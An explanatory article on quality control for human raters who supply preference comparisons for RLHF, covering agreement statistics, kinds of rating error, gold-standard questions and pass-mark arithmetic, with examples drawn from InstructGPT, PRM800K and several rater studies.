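# Quality control for human raters in large-scale feedback collection

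## How human ratings are collected and used in training

Companies that develop AI models pay large numbers of people to compare and score what the models write, then train the models on the results. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater is anyone paid to compare, score or correct model outputs. Researchers also use the terms annotator, labeler and crowd worker. Quality control for human raters consists of the steps a developer takes to keep their judgments reliable, including tests before hiring, practice sessions, test questions hidden among the real ones, limits on pace and hours, and rules for throwing out bad work.

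The basic unit of rating is the preference comparison, in which a rater sees one prompt with two responses and says which is better. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then use the reward model's scores to train the model that customers use.

Human raters still judge comparisons, but AI models now judge many too. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how they balance human and AI feedback, though the laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

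### From the prompt to the rating

Suppose someone asks a model why their sourdough bread comes out dense. The model writes two answers, and a rater has to choose between them. Answer A is four sentences long, gives short fermentation as the cause, and explains how to check for it. Answer B has headings and lists six causes, one of which is false.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented example of how a pair of responses reaches a rater. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe a team of about 40 contractors and some 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Customers wrote about four in five of those prompts, and raters wrote the rest. To save time, the raters ranked four to nine responses at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

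The rated responses normally come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Models write differently, and Lambert explains that ratings help most when they cover the kind of text the developer is about to score. A developer therefore cannot buy one large set of ratings and reuse it for years, so raters work on the model team's schedule.

Which answer is better depends on the instructions. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A careful rater might well pick the fuller answer B under the first rule and the sounder answer A under the second, and follow the instructions correctly both times.

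Some scales also let raters mark how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale that includes a tie and an eight-point scale that does not. Anthropic's early work used the eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a choice between the two responses before training, so the labels did not record the strength of the preference.

### The data vendor

Some developers hire raters directly, but many buy ratings from a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages the workforce. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth about $500,000. The buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor then delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks are mainly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches than of later ones. The data should visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week,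 though it may not if the team is new to the work. Lambert also reports repeated cases of vendors failing to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

AI training work has moved towards specialists. Mercor, one of the larger vendors, has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network, according to its chief executive. The company says its average pay is $111 an hour, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. The Swedish business site Dagens PS reported these company figures in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

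Vendors also select the raters. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a report on this labour market, describes entry interviews in which an AI avatar scores candidates on technical depth, cadence and enunciation. The last two have no obvious bearing on whether a person can recognize a sound answer. An anonymous contractor in the report said that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started, that tasks that ran over went unpaid, and that the project's workforce tripled. This is only one person's account, but it shows how a decision made two companies away from a rater can change her working conditions.

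### From the rating to the trained model

A reward model gives each response a single number, its reward. To learn from choices, it needs a rule that connects a pair of rewards to the probability of a choice, and developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. If the reward model gives response B a reward of 1.5 and response A a reward of 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a rater will prefer B. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 0 gives 50%.

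The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding ten to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against treating a reward model's scores as absolute measurements.

For each comparison, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picks B, as predicted, the penalty is 0.31 and the gap widens a little. If the rater picks A, the penalty is 1.31 and the gap narrows by about 2.7 times as much. When 73% of raters choose B and 27% choose A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 1. The reward gap in effect records how the votes split. Raters who click at random pull the split towards 50/50, while a mistake that most raters make in the same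 direction goes into the reward as if it were a preference.

The last stage of training uses the reward model in place of human raters. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on some 31,000 further prompts. The model wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and a learning algorithm adjusted the model towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A single human rating therefore slightly affects the model's answers to questions that no rater saw.

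Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict raters' choices by dividing their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the models had picked up something the groups had in common. However, a reward model that had learned the raters' mistakes would also score well, because both figures measure only how well the model predicts raters' choices.

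### Agreement and accuracy

The easiest evidence to collect about the quality of ratings is agreement between raters. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Among the InstructGPT raters it was 72.6%, which is less impressive than it sounds because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all comparisons.

Chance-corrected measures subtract this free agreement. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

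$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same proportion of each answer but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If raters choose the first and second responses equally often, p_e is 0.5, and a raw agreement of 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

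The correction has the largest effect when one answer is much more common than the other. In the following invented example, two raters check 100 responses for harmful content.

| | Rater 2: harmful | Rater 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: harmful** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Rater 1: harmless** | 5 | 89 | 94 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 responses out of 100. But each of them calls 94% of responses harmless, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 0.887. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), roughly 0.11. The raw figure hides the fact that, of the eleven responses which at least one rater flagged, both flagged only one. (Some statisticians think kappa too harsh on rare categories, and the scales that call one value "moderate" and another "substantial" are conventions without much behind them.)

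Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above, it is 0.12, close to kappa. Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have both answered every item, whereas alpha works for any number of raters, for incomplete data, and for ordered scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. Large rating projects, where each person rates only some of the items, usually need this flexibility.

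None of these measures shows whether the raters are right. Suppose ten people who have never baked compare the two sourdough answers, and all ten choose B because it looks thorough. If they do the same across a whole batch of questions, their agreement, kappa and alpha are all perfect, but their ratings still train the reward model to prefer a long list with an error over a short correct reply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes a related case in which a rater rewards confidence when the answer is wrong.

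Low agreement can mislead too. If 73% of careful people prefer one response, two of them picked at random will agree only about 61% of the time, even though neither has made an error. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. Ouyang and colleagues were not testing the value of screening, so this is not evidence that screening does harm, but it suggests that agreement is a poor measure of a rater's skill.

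To measure raters' accuracy, a developer needs a standard from outside the rater pool. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists one option, which is to compare ratings with "gold" answers written by the system's designers. This works to the extent that the designers are right. When a rating task has no right answer, the comparison measures only how closely raters match the designers' taste.

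### Why language differs from images

Much of today's quality control was developed for simpler labelling tasks, such as saying whether a photograph shows a cat. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why it works badly for preference comparisons.

Preference comparisons often have no true label. Whether a photograph shows a cat has a right answer, but given two acceptable answers to a question about sourdough, one reader will want the short one and another the long one. Lambert adds that even where correctness applies, both responses may be wrong and the rater picks the less wrong one. The extent of disagreement varies by dataset. Liu and colleagues estimated how a population of raters would split on each pair in four public collections. In three of them most pairs were unclear, and in one of those three, PKU, the split was mostly close to even. In the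 fourth, Skywork, most pairs had a clear winner. A check that marks raters against a single answer could work reasonably well on Skywork, but on PKU it would penalize many careful raters.

Differences in raters' preferences also affect the reward model, because it has to fit a single score to everyone's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when groups have different preferences, the standard method can implicitly weigh one group's preferences against another's by a rule that nobody chose.

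The other reason is that a developer cannot trace a model's results back to an individual rater. Before training, the developer pools each person's ratings with those of many others, and often with AI-generated data. The finished model is then put through dozens of different tests, some time after the rater has moved on. If it does worse than the last model, the scores don't show whether any particular rater was responsible. The developer therefore has to judge the rating work directly, while it is going on or soon after.

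### Where quality control acts

A developer or vendor can intervene at four points in the pipeline. Companies seldom disclose which practices they use. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' papers, found nothing in Google's early Gemini reports on whether the company filtered its preference data.

| Stage | Practice | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Screening test | Candidates rate sample items, and the developer compares their answers with its own. |
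| Selection | Experts or crowd workers | The developer decides whether the task needs specialists or a large general pool. |
| Training | Calibration session | Raters score shared examples and compare their answers with a reference and with each other. |
| Monitoring | Gold-standard question | An ordinary-looking task with a known answer sits among the real tasks. |
| Monitoring | Attention check | The rater meets an item that anyone who reads it will pass. |
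| Monitoring | Repeated question | The same or an equivalent item comes back to the same rater later. |
| Monitoring | Limits on time pressure and fatigue | The project allows enough time for each task and caps the hours of work. |
| Monitoring | Rules on AI use | The project bans, permits or supplies AI help, and may look for signs of undeclared use. |
| Filtering | Discarding or down-weighting | The developer drops the ratings of people who failed the checks, or counts them for less. |

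Nearly all of this requires control over the rater's work, which a developer loses when it collects preferences from its own users. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Because the user wrote the prompt, OpenAI cannot plant a question with a known answer, and it can't easily ask the same question twice. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes drawing the two responses from models of unequal strength. A user who reads them should choose the stronger model's response more than half the time, while a user who clicks at random will choose it about half the time. In its simplest form, the method assumes that the stronger model wins equally often on every user's questions, so a user whose questions both models handle equally well would look careless however closely they read.

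## Kinds of error in ratings

When a rater picks response B, the record contains only the choice. The rater may have clicked without reading, believed a false claim in B, or read both responses carefully and liked B better. A developer who treats all three cases as noise will choose the wrong remedy for some errors and throw out some good ratings.

### Six reasons for an unexpected rating

A careless error is a wrong or random rating from a rater who did not do the task. For example, a rater hurrying through the sourdough comparison clicks answer A without reading either answer, then clicks B on the next pair. These errors are unrelated to other raters' errors.

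Personal bias is a consistent tendency that one rater has and most others lack. For example, if a user asks what to pack for a week in Norway, a rater who dislikes lists will pick a response written as a paragraph over one written as a list, and would do the same on any similar pair. Personal bias also affects how raters use a scale. One of the seven raters for *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, marked the winner "Clearly better" in 61.2% of comparisons and almost never used one of the scale's three levels.

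With enough ratings from one person, a statistician can estimate that person's bias and remove it. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which presents a dataset of clinicians' ratings on mental healthcare questions, uses a statistical model with an offset for each clinician (a constant shift in their ratings) and a slope (how strongly they react to differences). The answer that the question's writer favoured sometimes ranked last of five without this correction, but always ranked in the top three with it.

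A shared error is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction. For example, when one response claims that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and the other denies it, many raters, including conscientious ones, pick the first because the myth is widespread.

Drift is a gradual change in how a rater or group applies the same instructions. Suppose the instructions ask for safe medical answers. In the first week, a rater comparing two responses about ibuprofen prefers the one that warns against heavy drinking. Two months later, after reading several hundred boilerplate warnings, the same rater finds the warning tiresome and prefers the response without it.

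A judgment is unstable when a careful rater answers the same item differently on different occasions. For example, a rater comparing two poems that are about equally good might pick one on Monday and the other on Thursday. A second *WorldJen* rater judged all 750 pairs twice and gave the same answer on 89.7% of them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes inconsistent feedback as particularly common in subjective tasks.

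Genuine disagreement occurs when careful raters differ because they hold different values or tastes. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a real case in which a user wants more things to do in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo and the other suggests shopping and craft beer, so a rater could choose either without making an error.

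| Kind | The same rater, shown the pair again | Other raters | What more raters do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | May switch at random | Make unrelated errors | Outvote it |
| Personal bias | Repeats the choice | Mostly lack the bias | Outvote it |
| Shared error | Repeats the choice | Make the same mistake | Make it look more certain |
| Drift | Moves slowly in one direction | May or may not drift too | Help only if they have not drifted too |
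| Unstable judgment | May switch | Often find the pair close too | Show that the pair is close |
| Genuine disagreement | Repeats the choice | Split | Measure the split |

Some cases fit two rows. Suppose a rater compares two answers about pension law, about 800 words each, and picks the longer one without reading either. This is a careless error because the rater did not do the task. If many raters take the same shortcut, their errors are no longer independent and also count as a shared error in favour of length. The carelessness matters to a manager deciding whether to keep the rater, and the shared error matters in training because the reward model learns to prefer longer answers.

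Whether a rater's preference counts as personal bias or genuine disagreement depends on the instructions. A rater who marks responses down for using lists is biased if the instructions say to ignore formatting, but genuinely disagrees with other raters if the instructions leave formatting to their judgment.

### Careless error as a coin flip

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues turn carelessness into a formula. On each comparison the rater pays attention with probability θ. An attentive rater prefers response A with probability p, which is the share of the whole population that would prefer it. An inattentive rater flips a coin. The probability q that the record shows a choice of A is then

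$$q = \theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

For example, if 80% of people would prefer A (p = 0.8) and raters pay attention to 70% of comparisons (θ = 0.7), the expected share of ratings favoring A is q = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so using q in place of p shrinks the gap from 1.39 to 0.90, though the reward model still ranks A first.

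Adding raters makes the majority vote more likely to identify the response the population prefers. With five such raters, the majority matches the population's preference about 85% of the time, compared with 94% for five fully attentive raters. With 25 of the less attentive raters, it matches about 99% of the time. However, adding raters does not correct the estimated size of the preference. Even with a million ratings, the estimate would be very close to 71%, and the developer would need to know θ to recover the 80% figure by subtracting 0.15 and dividing by 0.7.

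Liu and colleagues cite several reports of noise rates above 20% in preference datasets. A random guess between two responses matches the one the rater would have chosen with care half the time, so carelessness alone would produce a 20% error rate only if raters guessed on about 40% of comparisons. Some of the noise probably has other causes.

A rater can also be careless without ignoring the task completely. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a temperature variant, in which θ multiplies the reward gap:

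$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

At θ = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and at θ = 0 it is a coin flip. In between, the rater still responds to differences, but less sharply. The table compares the two models at θ = 0.7.

| Attentive raters who prefer A | Coin-flip model | Temperature variant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 57% |
| 80% | 71% | 73% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% |

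Raters who guess and raters who skim are expected to make errors at almost the same rate on close calls. On obvious ones, a rater who guesses still gets about half wrong, while one who skims gets most of them right. Very easy questions are therefore good for detecting guessing but much less useful for detecting skimming.

The two models also distort rewards differently. In the coin-flip model with θ = 0.7, no response can win more than 85% of the votes, so no reward gap can exceed 1.73, and the largest gaps shrink the most. In the temperature variant, every gap shrinks by 30%, so their relative sizes stay the same.

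### When carelessness depends on the item

Liu and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that θ is the same for every comparison. Real raters are more likely to lose patience with long or difficult pairs. Suppose they attend to 90% of short comparisons but only 30% of long ones, and 80% of the population prefers one response in each pair, whatever its length. The preferred response then gets 77% of the votes on short pairs and 59% on long ones. The reward gaps are 1.21 and 0.36, although they should be equal. A majority of five picks the population's favourite 92% of the time on short pairs and 67% on long ones.

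A reward model trained on these votes would barely distinguish good long answers from bad ones, and it would push the final model much harder to improve its short answers than its long ones. The developer could easily miss the problem. A quality check using only short pairs would give θ as 0.9, and one with equal numbers of short and long pairs would give 0.6, which is wrong for both kinds.

Tired raters may make systematic errors rather than random ones. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, point out that raters look for shortcuts, so they are more likely to judge by surface qualities such as fluency than by facts, which take effort to check. If most raters choose the more fluent response whenever a pair is hard to judge, their errors no longer cancel out.

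### Why more raters make a shared error worse

If each rater has an 80% chance of favouring a confident wrong answer, a majority of three will favour it 90% of the time, a majority of five 94%, and a majority of 25 more than 99.9%. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this arithmetic for juries in 1785. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to reach whichever verdict each juror is more likely to choose, whether it is right or wrong.

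A developer cannot tell from the votes whether 80% of raters recognized the better answer or 80% were misled into choosing the worse one, because the reward gap is 1.39 in both cases. The ten non-bakers who all chose the wrong sourdough answer presented the same problem.

Removing careless raters can strengthen a shared error, because the remaining ratings more closely reflect what attentive raters think, including their mistakes. If raters pay attention 70% of the time and otherwise choose randomly between two answers, and 80% of attentive raters choose the wrong answer, then the wrong answer gets 71% of the votes. Removing the random votes raises its share to 80%.

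### Confident writing and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues found a shared error among raters who were clearly paying attention. They hired native English speakers through Prolific, a site for recruiting research participants. One group marked specific faults in responses, such as factual errors and refusals to answer, and another gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. As a test, the researchers included responses that belonged to other prompts, and raters scored these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time.

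Refusals lowered the overall scores most. Factual errors and misstatements of material in the prompt lowered them far less. A reward model trained on such scores would penalize wrong answers much less than refusals.

The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write assertively or cautiously. They also checked 300 examples for each kind of fault themselves, to have something to compare the raters with. When the models had no special instruction, raters reported factual errors in 4.3% of responses and the researchers in 20.3%. For assertive responses the figures were 2.2% and 24.6%, and for cautious ones 7.1% and 12.5%. Raters thus reported the fewest errors in the group where the researchers found the most. (These figures leave out refusals, which were much more common among the cautious responses.)

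The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are imperfect, but a gap of 22 percentage points is hard to attribute to strictness. Lack of time may explain part of it. Raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair and their median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical rater must have spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of fault.

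Raters' general impressions of a response also seem to affect how they judge its specific qualities. Raters marked responses as less factual when they were paired with the wrong prompt, although this doesn't make their facts any less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people first decide whether a response is good and then find faults to match that judgment.

Agreement between raters did not reveal any of this. In the first experiment, agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure, which the researchers describe as good. The models they used, including Falcon and Llama 2, are long out of date, but people probably still tend to trust a confident tone.

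### A quarter of a dataset in doubt

Yeh and colleagues tried to separate the kinds of error in Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preference comparisons with one part on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. They ran eight high-scoring reward models on every pair and counted how many agreed with the human label. No model agreed with the label on 7.11% of pairs, and only one to three did on another 18.66%. Together these pairs make up about a quarter of the dataset, including 39% of the harmlessness part and 21% of the helpfulness part.

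To find out why, they drew 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement and asked three people to relabel all 160 and explain their choices. Unlike the original raters, these three could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad".

The next table shows how Yeh and colleagues sorted the doubtful cases by cause. "Reversed labels" are labels that all eight reward models and most of the new raters rejected. In "both bad" pairs, most new raters disliked both responses, and in "split votes", the new raters disagreed with each other. The last column matches each cause to the kinds of error defined above.

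| Cause | Reversed labels | Both bad | Split votes | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% | Careless or shared error |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% | Genuine disagreement |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% | Genuine disagreement |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% | Genuine disagreement or personal bias |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% | Forced guess |
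| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% | Forced guess |

Some labels are clearly wrong. When a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, the response originally labelled as better says to ask the dog, while the other suggests a bed and toys. Other cases are less clear. When a user asks how to organize a funeral after a friend's bereavement, Yeh and colleagues count it as a mistake to prefer the response that says to contact a funeral provider over the one that says to ask the friend first, but this looks more like a difference in taste.

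The 64% applies only to the group that no reward model agreed with, which is 7% of the dataset, so clear mistakes in that group make up less than 5% of all labels. Clear mistakes therefore explain much less than the whole doubtful quarter. The 64% is also an estimate from a sample of at most 40 pairs.

The forced guesses don't fit any of the six kinds. If both responses explain how to cheat in an exam and the rater has to pick the less harmful one, even a careful rater may have to guess. The resulting data look just like carelessness, but the form is at fault, so firing the rater would not fix the problem. Yeh and colleagues recommend offering a "both are bad" option. When cleaning the dataset, they also treated the causes differently, reversing the labels that all eight models rejected, removing harmlessness pairs with low agreement, and keeping the cases that depended on taste.

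All of this relies on reward models, which judge ratings imperfectly. The number of agreeing models is somewhat informative, because the new raters sided with the original label more often as that number rose. But reward models can also learn raters' bias toward long or confident responses. At least one of the eight was trained on a mixture that included Anthropic-HH, so it may have learned some of the dataset's errors as correct answers. At least two were trained on UltraFeedback, another public collection.

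Eight models with overlapping training data do not give eight independent judgments, and most of them can make the same error as easily as most people can. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their models may not match true human preferences. When all eight reject a label, a person has good reason to review it, but the label may still be right.

### How the format changes disagreement

Changing the rating format might affect what raters tell a developer more than adding an option does. In Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, 33 computer science students judged 720 pairs of responses from the same Anthropic data in two formats. In one, they scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better response and said how much better it was. Each pair went to two students, who judged it in both formats.

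Overall agreement was similar. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons. This is some evidence against the common belief that people compare responses more reliably than they score them.

However, the students disagreed about different pairs in each format. The size of the disagreement on a pair in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the most divisive pairs in the two formats overlapped by about a quarter. A student's choice between two responses matched the choice implied by their own separate scores 60% of the time. Two different students comparing the same pair agreed 59% of the time, which is almost as often. (After correction for chance the difference is larger, with a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40.)

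Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous in themselves and that disagreement depends largely on the task and the choice of raters. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. The difference between only two raters is a crude measure of how divisive a pair is, so the correlation between tasks would be low even if every pair had a fixed level of ambiguity. The students also did the two tasks at different times, and none repeated a task in the same format, so some of the change may come from unstable judgment that would have appeared even if the format had stayed the same. The results do support the narrower conclusion that a developer who has found the ambiguous pairs in one rating task cannot assume that the same pairs will divide raters in another.

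## Gold-standard questions

A gold-standard question, or gold question, tests a rater against a known answer. For example, a rater might compare two responses to a user who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level in Celsius. One response gives 100 degrees and the other, written in the same style, gives 90. A rater who reads both will pick the first, while one who clicks at random will pick it half the time.

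The developer keeps a score for each rater on the hidden gold-standard questions. If a rater does badly, the developer assumes that the rater's other ratings are poor too, and may retrain the rater, withhold a bonus or discard the work.

### Writing the questions and agreeing on the answers

A developer can write gold questions from scratch or pick them from the real tasks. Questions picked from real tasks are usually harder for raters to spot because they come from the same users and models as the other tasks. Several people who know the subject then answer each question separately, and the developer keeps the questions whose answers it trusts.

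Projects differ in how much agreement they require among annotators. *CEI* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand what people imply, used the majority label when two of three annotators agreed and sent the scenario to an expert when all three disagreed. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models know when to apply a user's stored preferences, kept only items on which all three annotators agreed. This rule excluded, for example, cases where unusual formatting would help some readers but seem wrong to others in formal communication. Both projects were building answer keys for models, but developers who test raters face the same choice. Requiring unanimity makes the key safer but removes the kind of case where raters most need good judgment.

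Answer keys can be wrong too. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, one listener judged 197 clips to provide a reference. On three of them, all seven labellers contradicted the listener in the same direction, and a second listen showed that the labellers were right. A developer should recheck any gold question that many otherwise good raters fail, but shouldn't automatically change the answer to match theirs, because a shared error, such as the Great Wall myth, produces the same pattern.

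A gold question needs the same layout, length and subject matter as the tasks around it, and the developer should vary its place in the queue and whether the right response comes first. The developer also needs to replace it, because raters remember questions and talk to each other. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu and colleagues mention programmatic gold, which produces new questions by altering items that already have labels, using manual audits to decide which alterations to make. For instance, a developer might take two copies of a correct cake recipe and raise the oven temperature to 400 degrees in one of them.

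### OpenAI's control questions in PRM800K

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) gives an unusually clear account of gold questions in a large project. To build the PRM800K dataset, OpenAI had a model based on GPT-4 solve mathematics problems step by step, and raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, raters stopped at the first wrong step.

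For each control question, OpenAI's researchers marked the steps that a rater could reasonably call incorrect. Accepting any of these steps, rather than only one, allows for disagreement among careful people about where an argument first goes wrong. Before the main phase, every rater answered 30 control questions, and OpenAI admitted only raters who agreed with the gold labels at least 75% of the time.

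The main phase had ten rounds. In each round, the team designated another 10 to 20 problems as control questions and gave them to raters at random points. It used the results to remove raters whose quality slipped too far and to write teaching material on common mistakes. When half the raters fail a question in the same way, the instructions probably need work, whereas a single rater's failure may be due to carelessness.

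The released data identify each rater by an anonymous code and flag the screening and control questions, so outsiders can compare how different raters answered the same ones. OpenAI left the answers to these questions out of training, so one cost of gold questions is paying for answers that the developer does not use as training data.

Mathematics suits the method well. A step is usually right or wrong, and OpenAI gave the raters the correct final answer to help them. Raters are also less likely to guess correctly than in a preference comparison, because they have to find the faulty step among several instead of choosing between two responses.

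Ten to 20 gold-standard questions give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. On 15 questions, the score of a rater who is right 90% of the time has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a fall from 90% to 80% between rounds could easily be luck.

### What a pass mark can separate

Suppose a developer gives raters 20 gold questions, each with two possible answers, and sets the pass mark at 15. If a rater gets each question right with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

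$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}a^k(1-a)^{20-k}$$

The table shows how often each of three hypothetical raters would pass this test and three variants of it. The first is careful throughout and right 90% of the time. The second always guesses, so *a* is 0.5. The third is careful on 60% of items and guesses on the rest, which under the coin-flip model gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

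| Rater | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 75 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful (90% accurate) | 99% | 87% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Careful on 60% of items (74%) | 58% | 20% | 46% | 4% |
| Guessing (50%) | 2% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The original test separates careful raters from guessers very well, but a rater who guesses on two items in five is more likely to pass than to fail. Raising the pass mark to 17 fails most such raters, but also fails 13% of the careful ones.

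Asking more questions doesn't help much unless the developer also moves the pass mark between the two accuracies it wants to tell apart. With 100 questions and the same 75% pass mark, the partly careful rater still passes 46% of the time because their 74% accuracy is so close to the pass mark.

The proportion of passing raters who are careful also depends on the mix of raters taking the test. If 70 out of 100 raters are careful, 20 are partly careful and 10 guess, about 81 will pass the original test, and one in seven of those will be partly careful. Repeated testing screens out more of the partly careful raters, who each have a 19% chance of passing three separate 20-question tests in a row, compared with 97% for careful raters.

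### Inspecting finished work instead

In expert inspection, a specialist reviews real tasks that a rater has already completed. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 scanned documents, used this method. Seven undergraduates received documents in batches of 1,000 from one category and recorded whether each belonged there. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers.

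Inspection covers the work the developer will use, and raters can't prepare for it by learning to recognize test questions. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to write a question about. The RVL-CDIP lead used the reviews partly to find places where the category criteria needed revising.

Having experts inspect each rater's answers takes a lot of expert time. If a project has 500 raters and checks 20 answers from each, experts have to make 10,000 judgments. If three experts instead agree on the answers to 100 gold questions, they make 300 judgments, and the developer can reuse the answers for every rater.

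A more basic problem with inspection is that some preference comparisons have no true label. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe inspection as the industry's workhorse but consider it poorly suited to such comparisons. On pairs that split careful people 73 to 27, an attentive rater would agree with an expert only 61% of the time, and a guesser would do so 50% of the time. To tell the two apart as reliably as the 20-question test does, the expert would have to inspect about 400 comparisons per rater.

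Inspectors can avoid some of this difficulty by checking raters' reasons as well as their choices. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about whether AI agents leak private information, raters explained their preferences in writing. An AI model flagged vague or weak explanations, and people reviewed the raters it flagged most often. The team then removed the raters it confirmed as poor, along with all their ratings. A reviewer can recognize an empty explanation without sharing the rater's taste. However, this approach puts good raters who write poorly at a disadvantage.

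### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

If experts cannot easily mark preferences, a developer needs to find comparisons that almost everyone would answer the same way. In their paper on these "golden questions", Liu and colleagues set out two criteria. The answer should be certain, because when careful people split evenly on a question, a developer can't judge a rater's effort from their answer. The question should also have the same format as the real tasks and come from the same distribution. Otherwise raters can spot it and make an effort only when they are being tested.

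Their selection method uses a reward model. For each pair, the model estimates the probability p̂ that people would prefer the first response, and the method computes a certainty score:

$$c = 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The score is 0 when the model predicts an even split and 1 when it predicts one outcome with certainty. For instance, a reward gap of 4 gives a probability of 98% and a score of 0.96. The developer takes the pairs with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues suggest using a few tens of pairs, or up to a hundred, and having human experts filter the candidates before use.

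The method was checked by comparing a reward model called Skywork with the existing labels in six public datasets. On the most certain tenth of the pairs, Skywork matched the labels more than 90% of the time in most datasets. It matched them less often over the full set of pairs, and two other reward models showed a similar pattern.

The result is good evidence that confidence is informative, though the test was somewhat generous. For PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses to risky requests, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The preferences in UltraFeedback, another of the six datasets, came from GPT-4, so a match there shows only that two AI models agree.

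Liu and colleagues then tried the questions on 90 raters recruited through Prolific. Each rater saw nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, including two gold questions, and chose the safer response in each pair. For 45 raters the gold questions looked like the rest, while the other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. Everyone received £1, plus £0.50 for getting both gold questions right, and was told in the task description that a check existed.

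The researchers measured accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy of raters who got both right | Accuracy of the others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

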